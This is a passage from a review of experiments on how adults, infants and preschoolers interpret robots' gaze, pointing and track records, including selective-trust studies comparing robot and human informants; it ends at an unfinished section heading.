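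The researchers have some evidence against this. In an earlier screen experiment by some of the same team, the sentence had no reliable effect when the gazer looked straight ahead. The gaze also had an effect after the remark about the weather, when neither bottle was relevant, which shows that it mattered independently of the sentence. But the researchers accept that they can't tell whether attention never moved towards the wrong bottle, or moved but was offset by the pull of the right one.

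### What a few milliseconds can show

In all three studies, the robot's gaze did not predict where the letter would appear, so the effects are evidence of shifted attention, not belief. They are also small. Responses in the 2012 study took about 450 milliseconds, and someone who would never act on a robot's advice could still respond 14 milliseconds sooner.

Arrows also shift people's attention, even though they cannot see. In *Attentional cueing* (2024), Schmitz, Strauss and colleagues showed 16 people simple line-drawn faces and arrows of matching size, neither of which predicted where a letter would appear. People responded about 11 milliseconds faster when the face or arrow pointed to the letter than after a neutral cue, and the study detected no difference between faces and arrows. A gaze-cueing effect of ordinary size is therefore not evidence that people treated a robot as a social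 partner, let alone a knowledgeable one.

Responses to faces and arrows differed in a second experiment, in which the letter always appeared on the side opposite to the one the cue indicated. Such a cue is perfectly informative to anyone who reverses it, much like the robot that nearly always turns to the wrong box. People benefited more consistently from reversing the arrows than from reversing the gaze, whereas someone who wanted only the information would have reversed both equally well. A gaze is apparently harder to override, which makes gaze cueing a poor measure of whether people treat a signal as informative.

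Onnasch, Kostadinova and Schweidler (2022), in *Humans Can’t Resist Robot Eyes*, tested 184 people online with arrows, photographed human eyes and two abstract designs for robot eyes. The robot eyes shifted attention but the human eyes did not, the reverse of what one would expect if the effect depended on a mind behind the eyes. The researchers suspect that the robot designs were easier to see because of their strong contrasts and clean lines. They call the response reflexive in their title, but the cues were right on 80% of trials, so participants had good reason to follow them on purpose.

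An older experiment by Henny Admoni and others found no reflexive shift of attention in response to robot faces, although people could tell which way the robots were looking. Onnasch and colleagues point out that the experiment included only eight cued trials.

Laboratory tasks of this kind also keep people still and make them wait for a cue. Schmitz, Miksch and Einhäuser (2026), in *Task-irrelevant human and robot head movements bias gaze in humans*, instead let people move through virtual corridors behind a human or robot figure. The 16 participants had no task except to walk behind it. In half the corridors, the figure turned its head towards three of the posters on the walls. Participants looked more to the side it turned to more often. When the robot turned to three posters on the right, they spent 10 percentage points more of their time looking right than left. When all three were on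 the left, they spent 7 points more looking left than right.

The researchers found no difference between the human and the robot, but with 16 people they could expect to detect only large effects. They also found no significant tendency to look specifically at the posters on the favoured side, rather than at that side in general. So people turned the same way as the robot but did not clearly show interest in what it had looked at. This may be because it was hard to tell from behind which poster the head was facing.

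These experiments can't isolate the effect of a robot's physical presence, because none of them showed people the same robot both on a screen and in the room. The effects were 17 milliseconds for the NAO with a clear view and up to 41 for iCub, compared with at most 15 for the photographs of EDDIE. But the physical robots turned their heads, while only the eyes moved in the photographs, and the delays and tasks also differed.

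### Deciding whether an agent wants something

Asking people to interpret a gaze is a more direct way to learn what they think it means. In *The influence of human agency beliefs on ascribing gaze-signalled communicative intent*, Hechler, Tidoni and colleagues (2025) did this online with a human-looking animated figure. The participants' task was to help the figure build a model out of blocks. On each trial, the figure looked at some of three blocks, and participants decided whether it was asking for one or only looking around. They then gave it a block or nothing.

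The figure looked three times. The researchers varied whether the second look was at the participant or at something else, and whether the first and third looks were at the same block or at different ones. Participants did the whole task twice, once when told that the gaze followed recordings of real human eye movements and once when told that an AI system had generated it. The figure behaved identically in both halves. The table gives the share of trials on which participants handed over a block.

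| What the figure did | Described as human-modelled | Described as AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| No eye contact, different blocks | 39.5% | 41.2% |
| No eye contact, same block twice | 61.4% | 59.9% |
| Eye contact, different blocks | 77.3% | 76.6% |
| Eye contact, same block twice | 97.3% | 98.3% |

The robot's gaze had a very large effect. Eye contact raised the share by 37 percentage points on average, and a repeated look raised it by about 21. With both cues, people were nearly unanimous and decided faster. This fits the theory of natural pedagogy, in which eye contact signals that what follows is meant for the observer. Hechler and colleagues suggest that the repeated look instead shows which object is relevant.

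The description had no significant overall effect. Its influence appeared only in a three-way interaction, so it depended on which combination of gaze cues the participant saw. Giving was slightly higher with the human label when one cue was present, and slightly lower when both or neither were, but the two descriptions did not differ significantly within any row of the table. Because each person had seen both descriptions, the researchers also analysed the two halves of the session separately, in case the order had hidden an effect. The interaction was not significant in either half.

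The abstract makes the result sound stronger, stating that people were more likely to see communicative intent in an ambiguous gaze if they believed a human was in control. That claim is based on differences of 1.5 and 0.7 percentage points. The largest difference in the table, 1.7 points, is in the opposite direction and comes from the case with neither cue. The abstract also reports 160 participants, which was the planned sample, but the researchers recruited 170 people and analysed 125. In their conclusion, they refer more cautiously to "numerical evidence".

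This doesn't refute the 2012 result. Wiese and colleagues contrasted a person in control with a mindless object, whereas Hechler and colleagues contrasted two kinds of computer model, one of which copied people. The measures also differ, and a label might affect the first shift of attention but not the considered judgement. Hechler and colleagues suggest another explanation, that people now take the intentional stance towards AI systems as readily as towards humans, but they did not measure this. Disbelief in the descriptions is unlikely to explain the weak result, because they excluded the nine people who expressed doubts.

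The label did affect what people said about the figure. Before each half, they expected the human-modelled version to communicate better and to be easier and more enjoyable to deal with. Their ratings after each half showed no such difference. When they compared the two versions directly at the end, they mildly preferred the human-modelled one's communication, pleasantness and naturalness, although the figure was the same in both halves.

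Because the figure looked human, the experiment tests the effect of beliefs about what controlled it, not responses to a robot's body. In an earlier experiment, members of the same team had found that eye contact and repeated looks worked for both robot-looking and human-looking figures. In either case, a participant who hands over a block has decided what the agent wants. This is separate from whether the agent knows anything useful, which no one could judge because the task had no right answers.

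### Learning how often a robot is right

In the other experiment by Perez-Osorio and colleagues, each trial did have a right answer, and the robot's gaze could help participants find it. Participants sat opposite iCub with a large screen lying flat between them and a container at each side. On each trial they took a blue or yellow cube. Two bars appeared, each part blue and part yellow, and the cube belonged in the container next to the bar with more of the cube's colour. The bars differed by 5 to 8 percentage points on easy trials and by 1 to 4 on hard trials.

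iCub looked down, then at the participant, and then turned its head and eyes towards one container. Participants had to wait for this before they could move the cube, so they had almost five seconds to form their own view. They then learned whether they had been right, and gained or lost two points. Each person sorted 120 cubes.

The robot looked at the correct container 80% of the time for 24 of the 49 participants and 50% of the time, no better than chance, for the other 25. The table shows how often people put the cube in the wrong container.

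| Trial | Robot right 80% of the time | Robot right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Hard, robot looked the right way | 16% | 20% |
| Hard, robot looked the wrong way | 31% | 22% |
| Easy, robot looked the right way | 3% | 4% |
| Easy, robot looked the wrong way | 4% | 5% |

People with the unreliable robot did about equally well whichever way it looked, so they had evidently learned to ignore it. People with the reliable robot also ignored it on easy trials, but on hard trials they made nearly twice as many errors when it looked the wrong way as when it looked the right way. Their error rate when it looked the wrong way was 31%, compared with 22% for the unreliable-robot group on the same kind of trial, which is hard to explain unless they were relying on the robot.

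Perez-Osorio and colleagues call this the cost of reliance. The benefit is less certain. On hard trials where the robot looked the right way, the reliable group made errors 16% of the time and the other group 20%, but the difference was not significant. The gap between 16% and 31% within the reliable group doesn't show that correct looks helped, since it would also appear if they did nothing and wrong looks misled people. A group that sorted cubes with no gaze to follow would have provided a baseline.

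People's reliance on the robot seems to have been quite well calibrated. If the reliable robot was right 80% of the time on hard trials as well as easy ones, the group that worked with it made errors on about 19% of hard trials, and copying it every time would have produced 20% errors. The other group's error rate was 21%. The robot and an unaided person were therefore about equally accurate on hard trials, so people had little to gain or lose by following it. On easy trials, people were right about 95% of the time, so if the rule is to go with whoever is more accurate, they were correct to ignore a robot that was right 80% of the time.

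This is much better evidence than a gaze-cueing effect that people can treat a robot's gaze as informative. Participants used the gaze when it had a good record and they needed it, and it changed what they did with the cube. The experiment doesn't show how quickly they learned, because the analysis pooled all the trials. It also doesn't show that the robot's eyes or apparent mind contributed anything. A lamp that lit up beside the correct container 80% of the time might have had the same influence, as the instrument account would predict.

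An earlier version of the task gives some reason to think that the social setting matters too. According to Perez-Osorio and colleagues, people followed the robot's gaze more when they scored points with it as a team than when they scored only for themselves. The scoring rule did not affect how often the robot was right, so someone who treated it purely as an instrument would have had no reason to follow it more.

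### Eyes, arrows and wrong cues on an industrial robot

Eyes on a factory robot could show a nearby worker where its arm will move next, and some of these robots carry a screen that can display them. In an earlier experiment, the team that ran the 2026 studies described below put eyes, arrows or nothing on such a screen, without telling participants that the cues predicted the arm's movement. The eyes led people to look at the right target sooner, but people were no quicker to say where the arm was going, and many reported that they hadn't used the cues.

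In *Predictive robot eyes shape visual attention, performance, and trust*, Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch (2026) then improved the design and ran it twice, with 42 people each time. They explained and demonstrated the cues and made the directions easier to tell apart. The robot, Sawyer, had one arm and a display. On each trial the arm moved to one of six coloured squares, and participants picked the square on a tablet as early as they could. A quick answer left them more time for a memory task. Participants could also ignore the display and watch the arm until its destination became obvious.

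This time the eyes did speed up people's answers. In the first study, participants took 3.7 seconds on average with eyes, 4.1 with arrows and 4.4 with no cue. In the second, they took 3.6, 3.8 and 4.1 seconds. Before any errors occurred, people answered significantly faster with eyes than with no cue. Eyes and arrows did not differ significantly in either study alone, which is unsurprising with 14 people in each group. When the researchers combined the two studies in an exploratory analysis, eyes had a small advantage over arrows before the errors and no reliable one afterwards.

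If eyes really are better than arrows here, the reason may simply be that people used the eyes more. In the first study, 10 of the 14 people who saw eyes said they used them often or always, compared with 5 of the 14 who saw arrows. The eyes probably did not help by making the robot seem to have a mind, since they did not significantly raise participants' ratings of how far the robot could plan and act in either study.

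After 18 correct cues, the display indicated the wrong square twice in a row. Over the next six trials, people in both cue groups answered more slowly, and the eyes no longer gave a significant advantage over no cue. Eye tracking suggested that people were checking the arm more closely before they answered. This caution may have been reasonable even though the cue had been right 18 times out of 20, because two failures in a row could mean that something had broken, and waiting for the arm was an easy way to find out. During the last 12 trials, which contained no wrong cues, answers became faster again and part of the advantage returned.

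Trust ratings also fell and recovered. In the first study, people who saw eyes gave an average rating of 3.8 on a five-point scale before the wrong cues, 2.4 after them and 3.4 at the end. For people who saw arrows, the averages were 4.1, 3.2 and 3.9. The second study found a similar pattern. In both studies, the people who saw eyes ended with the lowest trust, although they had answered fastest on average. The overall difference in trust between the groups was significant only in the first study. Still, a manufacturer who chose a display by trust ratings alone would have rejected the eyes in both studies, and workers would have been slower to anticipate the arm.

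## Experiments on infants and preschoolers reading a robot's gaze, pointing and responsiveness

Adults have already heard a good deal about robots, so it is hard to separate their response to a robot's gaze from their beliefs about robots. Infants have few such beliefs. Samuli Linnunsalo of Tampere University, whose work *Robots’ eye contact elicits human-like responses in infants* (Dolan, 2024) describes, points out that infants don't know what humanoid robots are for, or that anyone expects them to treat robots as social partners.

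Linnunsalo's team sat 114 infants aged 6 to 8 months in front of a live NAO robot, a person and a vase. The infants looked longer at the robot and the person than at the vase. Their smiling muscles were more active when the robot or the person looked straight at them, and their heart rates slowed more, a sign of attention, when either looked away. But the vase had no eyes, so the infants might have responded the same way to almost any object with eyes.

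Researchers can also measure whether infants follow a robot's gaze separately from whether they learn from it. They can record whether an infant looks where the robot looked, then test what the infant has learned about the object there. Following alone may show very little about what the infant understands. In *Infants Learn to Follow Gaze in Stages*, Silverstein, Feng and colleagues (2021) describe theories in which infants pick up gaze following through simple social rewards, without understanding anyone's mental states. Other researchers had already trained a robot to follow gaze in this way.

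Çetinçelik, Rowland and Snijders (2021), in *Do the Eyes Have It?*, reviewed 77 articles and found considerable evidence that a human partner's gaze helps infants learn about objects and connect them with words. They think gaze probably helps more than other things that catch an infant's attention, but few studies have compared the two directly.

### Following a gaze without learning from it

In a study published in 2009, Laura O'Connell, Diane Poulin-Dubois and two colleagues at Concordia University in Montreal tested whether 18-month-olds could learn a word from a robot. The manuscript is a chapter of co-author Demke-Pettigrew's thesis, *Infants' understanding of the epistemic nature of eye gaze* (2008). Each infant played with one unfamiliar toy while another lay in front of the robot, a 46-centimetre humanoid with movable eyes. The robot named a toy four times (for example, "It's a dax!")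 while looking at either the infant's toy or its own. A human experimenter then offered both toys and asked for the dax.

The 26 infants in this experiment tended to look where the robot looked, but they didn't learn the word. They chose the robot's toy 51% of the time when the robot had looked at it and 50% when the robot had looked at their own. Another 25 infants, who heard the words from a person, chose the speaker's toy 64% of the time when she had looked at it and 41% when she had looked at their own. In a third experiment, 28 infants first watched the robot chat and play a copying game with the experimenter for a minute, and they still chose at chance.

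O'Connell and her colleagues concluded that the infants didn't think the robot meant to name anything. However, the infants also followed the robot's gaze less often than the person's, so they had fewer chances to connect the word with the right toy. When the speaker looked at its own toy, infants looked there on average on 2.4 of the four trials with the person, 1.5 with the robot, and 1.0 with the robot they had seen chatting. In both robot conditions they turned to their parent more often, perhaps for guidance.

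As the manuscript suggests, the infants may also have doubted that a robot knows what things are called. Names are conventions among speakers, and few 18-month-olds have met a talking robot. An infant with this doubt would distrust the robot about words but might still trust it about where things are.

In another experiment in Demke-Pettigrew's thesis, eighteen-month-olds watched films in which a person or a robot faced an object as its location was revealed. The agent's eyes were either uncovered or blindfolded. The infants then saw pictures of the same agent pointing to the right place and to the wrong one. They looked longer at the picture of the person pointing to the wrong place, which suggests surprise, but not at the equivalent picture of the robot. They apparently expected a person's pointing to be accurate and had no expectation about the robot's. But they tended to look longer at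 the wrong picture even when the person had worn the blindfold, so they may have trusted people in general rather than only people who had seen the object.

Twelve-month-olds also follow a robot's gaze without learning from it as they do from a human's. In *The power of human gaze on infant learning* (Okumura, Kanakogi and colleagues, 2013), infants watched videos of a human or a robot gazing at an object. They followed both gazes, but only the human's led them to process the object more thoroughly and to prefer it. Longer looking did not produce these effects without the human gaze, so extra viewing time can't explain the difference. In a separate eye-tracking test, 12-month-olds expected an object to appear where a human had looked, but not where a robot had. Ten-month-olds followed both gazes without forming this expectation for either.

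In *Can infants use robot gaze for object learning?*, Okumura and colleagues had the robot speak as well as look at an object. Twelve-month-olds paid more attention to the object and processed it better when the robot spoke, but non-verbal sounds did not have this effect. This fits the theory of natural pedagogy, since speech can be a signal of teaching. The result also means that a robot on a screen can help an infant learn about an object. Learning the object's name seems to be harder, since infants did not learn names from the robot in Montreal, which also spoke.

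Whether infants respond less to a robot than to a human can depend on what the robot does. *The understanding of congruent and incongruent referential gaze in 17-month-old infants* tracked the eyes of 32 infants and found that an agent's gaze affected their attention to a target more when the agent was human. But when Manzi and colleagues (2022), in *Infants’ Prediction of Humanoid Robot’s Goal-Directed Action*, showed 30 infants of the same age an agent reaching for a target, the infants anticipated the robot's reach as well as the human's. One possible reason is that a hand's movement, unlike a gaze, shows where it is going even if the agent can't see.

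### Robots that infants have seen respond

Infants may follow a gaze more readily once they have evidence that the gazer notices its surroundings. Beier and Carey (2013) summarise earlier experiments in which infants followed an unfamiliar object's apparent gaze if the object had a face or responded to what they did, but not otherwise.

Meltzoff, Brooks and colleagues (2010), in *‘Social’ robots are psychological agents for infants*, tested whether watching a robot respond to somebody else would be enough for infants to follow its gaze. They assigned 64 infants aged 18 months to four groups. In the social group, a metallic humanoid half a metre tall answered an adult's questions by nodding or touching the right part of its body, and the two copied each other's arm movements. In the other three groups, the adult sat still while the robot moved, the two acted out of step, or the robot stayed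 still while the adult talked to it. The adult then left the room, and the robot turned its head four times towards one of two objects at the infant's sides.

| What the infant had seen | Infants who followed at least once | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Robot and adult respond to each other | 13 of 16 | 0.56 |
| Robot moves, adult sits still | 7 of 16 | 0.38 |
| Robot and adult act out of step | 9 of 16 | 0.06 |
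| Adult talks and gestures, robot stays still | 3 of 16 | −0.31 |

The score is the number of turns on which the infant looked first at the correct object, minus the number on which they looked first at the wrong one. It is a better measure than the number of infants who followed at least once, because an infant looking around at random could easily be counted as a follower. Nine infants in the out-of-step group were counted as followers, even though the group looked the wrong way almost as often as the right way.

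Only the social group's average was reliably above zero, and it was small for a scale that runs to four. It was just 0.18 higher than the average for infants who saw the robot move beside a motionless adult. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that infants discount a robot that ignores people than that they need to see a conversation. But the lowest-scoring group was also the only one in which the robot did not raise its arms to attract attention during the test, which could explain its low score.

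Meltzoff and colleagues suggest that infants start with some belief about whether the robot can perceive things and update it in a Bayesian way as evidence comes in. They point out that a robot could hardly copy an arm movement from a distance without some way of detecting it. On this interpretation, the infants were learning whether the robot could perceive its surroundings. Evidence that it could would give them a reason to follow its gaze, even though they had not seen whether its gaze led to anything interesting. The researchers describe this as seeing the robot as a psychological agent, but infants would have the same reason to follow its gaze if they believed only that its sensors worked.

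In the Montreal experiments, a similar minute of conversation did not increase gaze following among infants of the same age. These infants had all already seen the robot move or heard it talk, so they may have learned little new from the conversation.

### What preschoolers think a robot likes

Older children can answer questions about what a look means. In *Preschoolers attribute preferences in response to human but not robot gaze*, Manzi, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) tested 58 Italian children aged 3 to 5 individually at their kindergartens. Each child watched six ten-second videos on a touchscreen, three of a woman and three of Robovie, a humanoid robot on wheels whose eyes always point the same way as its head. In each video, the woman or robot looked at the child for four seconds and then at one of two objects for six. The experimenter asked which object the woman or robot liked, and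 which one the child liked. The researchers had checked beforehand that children liked the objects in each pair about equally.

| Question | Woman's gaze | Robot's gaze |
|---|---|---|
| Which object does she or it like? | 1.95 out of 3 | 1.53 out of 3 |
| Which object do you like? | 1.35 out of 3 | 1.70 out of 3 |

Each score is the number of times the child picked the object the face had looked at, so guessing would average 1.5. Children chose that object about 65% of the time when asked what the woman liked and 51% when asked what the robot liked, a barely significant difference (p = 0.043). Neither the woman's gaze nor the robot's had a significant effect on what the children said they liked themselves.

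The children also answered 23 questions about whether a human or a robot can do things such as think, decide or be happy. Those who credited the human with more thoughts and positive feelings were more likely to say that the woman liked what she looked at (a correlation of 0.36). The article says this explains 36% of the variation, but squaring the correlation gives about 13%, close to the adjusted figure of 12% that the article also reports. Passing a standard test of understanding that other people can hold false beliefs made no difference.

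For the robot, the corresponding correlation was 0.02. Children who saw more of a mind in the robot were no better at reading its gaze, though they should have been if children need to see a mind behind a gaze to interpret it. The children did attribute a mind to the robot. On a scale from 0 to 2, they gave it 1.38 for thoughts and positive feelings, compared with 1.43 for the human. The gap was wider for sensory abilities, with 1.14 for the robot and 1.53 for the human. They may have doubted that the robot could see the objects, although children who credited it with better senses did not read its gaze significantly better either.

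Another, simpler possibility is that some children found the direction of Robovie's head harder to make out than the woman's gaze. After each video, the experimenter asked only about liking, not which object the face was looking at.

Manzi and colleagues report that adults who did an earlier version of the task inferred preferences from both gazes but, like the children, did not change their own stated preferences. The researchers suggest that adults have more experience with non-human agents, or that they treat the robot as a depiction of a social agent, as Clark and Fischer propose. If the adults were describing the character the robot depicts, their answers don't show that they thought the robot itself had preferences.

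### Learning names and places from a robot

Preschoolers use robots' signals when they want to know something. Breazeal, Harris and colleagues (2016), in *Young Children Treat Robots as Informants*, introduced 17 children aged 3 to 5 to two furry robots with animated faces. A hidden operator made one robot look at whoever was speaking. While speaking, the other robot looked at the child, but otherwise it looked in random directions. Its other movements were a replay of the responsive robot's from an earlier session. Each robot told the child about its favourite animal. Later the experimenter brought out an animal that nobody could name and asked the child which robot to ask.

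Fourteen of the 17 children chose the responsive robot. The robots then gave the animal different names, and 11 children accepted the responsive robot's name, three accepted the other's and three accepted neither. The result for names narrowly missed significance, and each measure came from a single question. The children gave the two robots almost the same number of stickers and were about equally keen to play with each again, so liking one robot more does not seem to explain their choices.

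The responsive robot had not shown that it knew more about animals, but the children had some reason to ask it rather than the other one. A robot that looks at the wall while someone is talking to it may have missed what they said, or may not be working properly. The children still remembered as many facts from the unresponsive robot as from the responsive one, so Breazeal and colleagues have better evidence that responsiveness matters when children must choose between robots than that children need it to learn from one.

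*Children use non-verbal cues to learn new words from robots* (Kory Westlund, Dickens and colleagues, 2017) tested whether children can use a robot's gaze to learn a word, and compared the robot with a person. The speaker named one of two pictured animals, and the child had to use the speaker's gaze and body orientation to tell which. According to MIT Media Lab's *Social robots as learning companions*, children later identified the right animals at chance when the pictures had been close together and above chance when they had been further apart, whether the speaker was the robot or the person. Unlike the 18-month-olds in Montreal, the preschoolers could therefore learn words from a robot's gaze, provided that it clearly singled out one picture.

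Pointing is less ambiguous. Verhagen, Van Den Berghe and colleagues note in *Children's reliance on the non-verbal cues of a robot versus a human* (2019) that when a person points to one thing and names another, children rely more on the pointing than on the name. Pointing also lets researchers give a robot a track record without having it speak. In *Do preschoolers trust a competent robot pointer?* (2024), Baumann, Goldman and colleagues showed 3-year-olds a robot that pointed to a toy in a transparent box and a human who pointed to an empty one. Both then pointed to opaque boxes, and the child had to find a hidden toy.

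The children asked the robot for help more often than the human, and correctly said that the robot had been the accurate one. But they were equally willing to accept the location either one indicated, so they did not consistently act on what they knew about accuracy. Asking the robot more often is weak evidence of trust by itself, because a child may just enjoy asking a robot.

*Children Selectively Trust Informative Gestures from Non-Agentic Robots* (Goldman, Poulin-Dubois and Baumann, 2026), presented in May, describes two studies that suggest this changes with age. Three-year-olds again noticed which source was accurate but hesitated to accept an accurate robot's answer over an inaccurate human's. Five-year-olds accepted the accurate robot's answer even though the robot showed minimal agency. They apparently gave more weight to past accuracy than to whether the source was human or seemed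 to have a mind.

### Live interaction, track record or age

A robot's presence in the room is neither necessary nor sufficient for children to learn from it. Adding speech was enough to make a robot on video useful to 12-month-olds, and infants did not learn words from the robot in Montreal even though it was in the room. Still, the robots that failed to convey anything were often on a screen, as in Okumura's first experiment and the Robovie videos, whereas Breazeal's robots were in the room. There is better support for the importance of some sign that the robot is addressing the child or noticing what happens. Manzi and colleagues suggest that preschoolers need speech or responsive behaviour in addition to gaze.

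A visible track record can't explain most of the differences, because only the pointing and gesture experiments provided one. In the two word and animal studies, children learned from the robots without any proof that the robots were accurate. The track record does seem to explain why 5-year-olds were willing to prefer a robot to a person.

An explanation based on age fits the broad pattern, in which infants follow a robot's gaze without learning from it and adults readily interpret it. It fits the Robovie result less well, because the children in that study were just over 5 on average, about the age at which Goldman's participants accepted an accurate robot's answers. The older children were also no better than the younger ones at saying what the robot liked.

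The questions children were asked may explain more. A 5-year-old can believe that a robot knows where a toy is, or what an animal is called, without believing that it likes anything. That child could reasonably guess when asked which object Robovie prefers, and still follow its gaze to find a toy. This would not explain why 18-month-olds failed to learn words. Their age and weaker gaze following remain likelier reasons for that. Researchers could test the explanation by showing all the children the same Robovie videos, then asking some which object the robot likes and others which object it is naming. If the explanation is right, only the second group should do better than chance.

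## Experiments in which children choose whom to believe

A child who accepts a robot's name for an animal may be judging what the robot knows, or may believe whatever anyone says. Selective-trust experiments separate these possibilities by giving children a reason to doubt some of what they hear. Most of these experiments use the names of objects. Preschoolers know enough names to notice when a speaker gets one wrong, but they can't work out an unfamiliar name by themselves.

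### One session, trial by trial

Mao (2025), in *How do children trust STEM And Non-STEM information from robots?*, followed the standard two-informant procedure, with a robot and a woman as the informants. Each child sat with the researcher in a quiet room at a kindergarten and looked at a screen that showed a still picture of a Nao robot, which had a synthetic voice, and a video of the woman.

When a cup appeared, the robot called it a cup and the woman called it a shoe. The researcher then asked the child what the object was called. The woman also called a key a spoon and a ball a book, while the robot named both correctly.

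The child then saw an unfamiliar object, and the researcher asked whether the child wanted to ask the robot or the woman about it. The robot called it a "kaka" and the woman called it a "hoho", and the child had to say which name was right. After that, the child said which of the two was good at answering the question. Two more unfamiliar objects followed. For about half of the children, the woman was accurate and the robot was not.

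The main measure is usually "endorsement", which means accepting an informant's answer. A child who guesses between two answers will, on average, endorse the accurate informant half the time, or 1.5 times in three trials. One guesser in eight would endorse that informant in all three trials, so a single child's score is weak evidence. Researchers therefore compare a group's average with 50%.

That comparison can mislead when only one informant is a robot. A child who always picks the robot gets a perfect score if the robot has been accurate and zero if the woman has. Researchers therefore need one group of children who saw an accurate robot and another who saw an accurate woman. The difference in how often the two groups choose the robot shows how much accuracy affects their choices, and the average of the two rates shows whether children favour one informant whatever its record.

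### One informant or two

When two informants disagree, the child's choice between them shows which one the child trusts more, but not how much the child trusts either. Suppose a child thinks a robot names things correctly 90% of the time and a woman does so 95% of the time. The child should choose the woman's answer whenever the two disagree, but still accept nearly everything the robot says when it is the only informant.

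Other experiments give each child only one informant, accurate for some children and inaccurate for others, and measure whether the child accepts its answers. This design is closer to learning from a robot tutor, since usually nobody else is there giving different answers. It can also show whether a robot's mistakes make children reject what it says.

This design makes it harder to tell why children reject what a speaker says. In *Knowing How You Know*, toddlers learned new words from a speaker who had named familiar things correctly, but not from one who had used the wrong names. Toddlers in both groups still recognised familiar words, so general confusion is unlikely to explain the difference. But simple associations could have led toddlers to ignore an odd speaker without judging that speaker untrustworthy.

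### Two robots with different records

The simplest way to test whether a robot's track record matters to children is to make both informants robots, so that a general liking for robots can't affect the choice. Brink and Wellman presented two experiments with 3-year-olds in *A Human-like Mind Improves Preschoolers Trust in Robots* (2018) and published them in full in 2020. *What makes a good robot teacher?* (Young, 2020) describes the published versions. In one, 60 children watched videos of a woman sitting between a purple Nao robot and an orange one. She asked the robots to name familiar things, such as a hairbrush and a teddy bear, and one got every name right while the other got every name wrong. When the robots later gave different names for unfamiliar objects, the children preferred to learn from the robot that had been accurate.

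Geiskkovitch, Thiessen and colleagues obtained a similar result in *What?*, using two Naos on a table in front of the child. They tested 17 children aged 3 to 5 at a daycare centre in Winnipeg. After the robots had named four familiar objects, each robot said that the unfamiliar object in front of it was a "ferber", and the experimenter asked the child to hand over the ferber. Because both robots used the same word, the children could not choose based on which name sounded better. Over four trials, they handed over the accurate robot's object 71% of the time, significantly more than chance.

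In a harder version, both robots called their objects a "gilly", and the experimenter asked for the "cheena", a word neither had used. A child who believed the accurate robot should have concluded that its object was the gilly and the other was the cheena. But the children picked the accurate robot's object 43% of the time, which was not reliably different from guessing. Geiskkovitch and colleagues suggest that the children may have forgotten which of the two identical robots had made the mistakes. Boys mostly answered as expected and girls mostly did not, but this comparison was unplanned and included only 10 boys and 7 girls.

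The robots also gave conflicting instructions about where to put a basket of toys, once after the ferber trials and once at the end. The children did not reliably obey the accurate robot. On the second occasion, 13 of the 17 chose the place the inaccurate robot named, though the researchers report no significant difference. Perhaps this isn't surprising, because the robots were telling the children what to do, and being good at naming objects gives a robot no special authority over where a basket goes.

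### A robot against a person

Stower, Kappas and Sommer compared a robot with a human in an online study of 111 children aged 3 to 6. Each child watched videos in which the robot and the human named objects. For some children only the robot was reliable, for some only the human, and for the rest both were. When one was unreliable, children tended to accept the name the other gave to an unfamiliar object. When both were reliable, children leaned towards the robot.

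Past accuracy can't explain the children's preference for the robot, because the robot and the human both had perfect records. The children may have liked the robot more. They also tended to choose it as a friend, a teacher, and someone to tell a secret to (Dolan, 2024, *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans*). If two sources seem equally good, children have no reason not to choose the more appealing one, so this preference doesn't show that they would believe a likeable robot that gives wrong answers.

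The children also tended to say that an unreliable human did things on purpose, but they did not say this of an unreliable robot. In Sperber and colleagues' terms, wrong names counted against a human's benevolence but perhaps only against a robot's competence, and doubts about either are a good reason to distrust the next name.

Mao tested 107 children aged 4 to 6 in southeastern China, and asked about science and mathematics as well as names. For each topic, a new robot and a new woman first answered easy questions, such as whether ice melts when it gets hot or cold. The two then disagreed about things the children could not know, such as whether an unfamiliar red object floats. The table shows how often the children accepted the robot's answer.

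| Subject | Robot had been accurate | Woman had been accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Names of objects | 87% | 23% |
| Physical science | 75% | 36% |
| Life science | 71% | 33% |
| Mathematics | 73% | 28% |

The informants' track records influenced the children's choices in every subject. The average of the two columns is between 50% and 55% in each row, so the children had little overall preference for either informant. Contrary to Mao's expectation, they did not favour the robot for science and mathematics or the woman for everyday names. At this age, children apparently don't treat robots as science experts, at least when they have just seen how well the robot answers.

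Accuracy made more difference for names (a gap of 64 percentage points between the columns) than for the other subjects (38 to 45 points). Mao suggests that this is because science is more abstract and harder for young children to evaluate. Children may also have had hunches about the science questions, which should make them less swayed by even a good informant. A child can look at a red object and think that it will float, but nothing about an object suggests that it is a kaka and not a hoho.

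Children do not always believe the informant they choose to ask. When the woman had been accurate about physical science and the robot inaccurate, children asked the robot on 51% of trials but accepted the woman's answer on 64%. Mao's abstract describes the children as inclined to ask the inaccurate robot, although 51% is close to an even split.

### Why an inaccurate person gets more trust than an inaccurate robot

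Differences in how children treat robots and people are easier to see when each child hears one informant than when a robot and a person compete. Li and Yow (2024), in *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant more*, tested 120 Singaporean children aged 3 to 5. Each child watched a Nao robot or a woman name familiar objects, either correctly or incorrectly, and then heard the same informant name new ones. Asia Research News' *Robots versus humans* adds that the woman copied the robot's movements, and that a separate experimenter asked the questions so that children would not feel they had to agree with the informant.

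Children of all ages trusted an accurate robot about as much as an accurate woman. Children under about four and a half trusted an inaccurate robot less than an inaccurate woman, while older children distrusted both about equally. In an earlier abstract, *Do children really have a trust bias?*, Li and Yow reported that preschoolers rejected names from inaccurate robots but not from inaccurate humans, without mentioning the change with age.

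Geng, Zeng and Huang (2025), in *Living in a digital ecology*, found much the same pattern in 180 Chinese preschoolers, whose average age was just over 4. Each child met a robot, a voice assistant or a human that was either accurate or inaccurate. Children trusted the robot and the voice assistant if they had been accurate and distrusted them if they had not, but generally trusted even inaccurate humans. Most of these children were probably about as old as the younger group in Singapore, so the two studies agree well. The result for the voice assistant also suggests that children can judge a machine by its record even if it has no humanlike body.

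Li and Yow think younger children may rely more on who the informant is, and older children more on what the informant knows. They add that children who have met few robots may see them as less trustworthy than people.

Forgiving the woman may also be reasonable. A 4-year-old has heard adults name thousands of things correctly, so a few wrong names are weak evidence that an adult is unreliable, but they are all the evidence the child has about a robot they have just met. If this explanation is right, children should also become more forgiving of a robot's mistakes after several weeks with an accurate robot. Neither study tested this, since each gave the children only a brief series of names to judge by.

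The explanation would not fit the older children, who rejected the inaccurate woman too, although they have heard even more correct names from adults. They may have learned that people vary, so one adult's mistakes are evidence about that adult, regardless of what other adults know.

### When a good robot starts making mistakes

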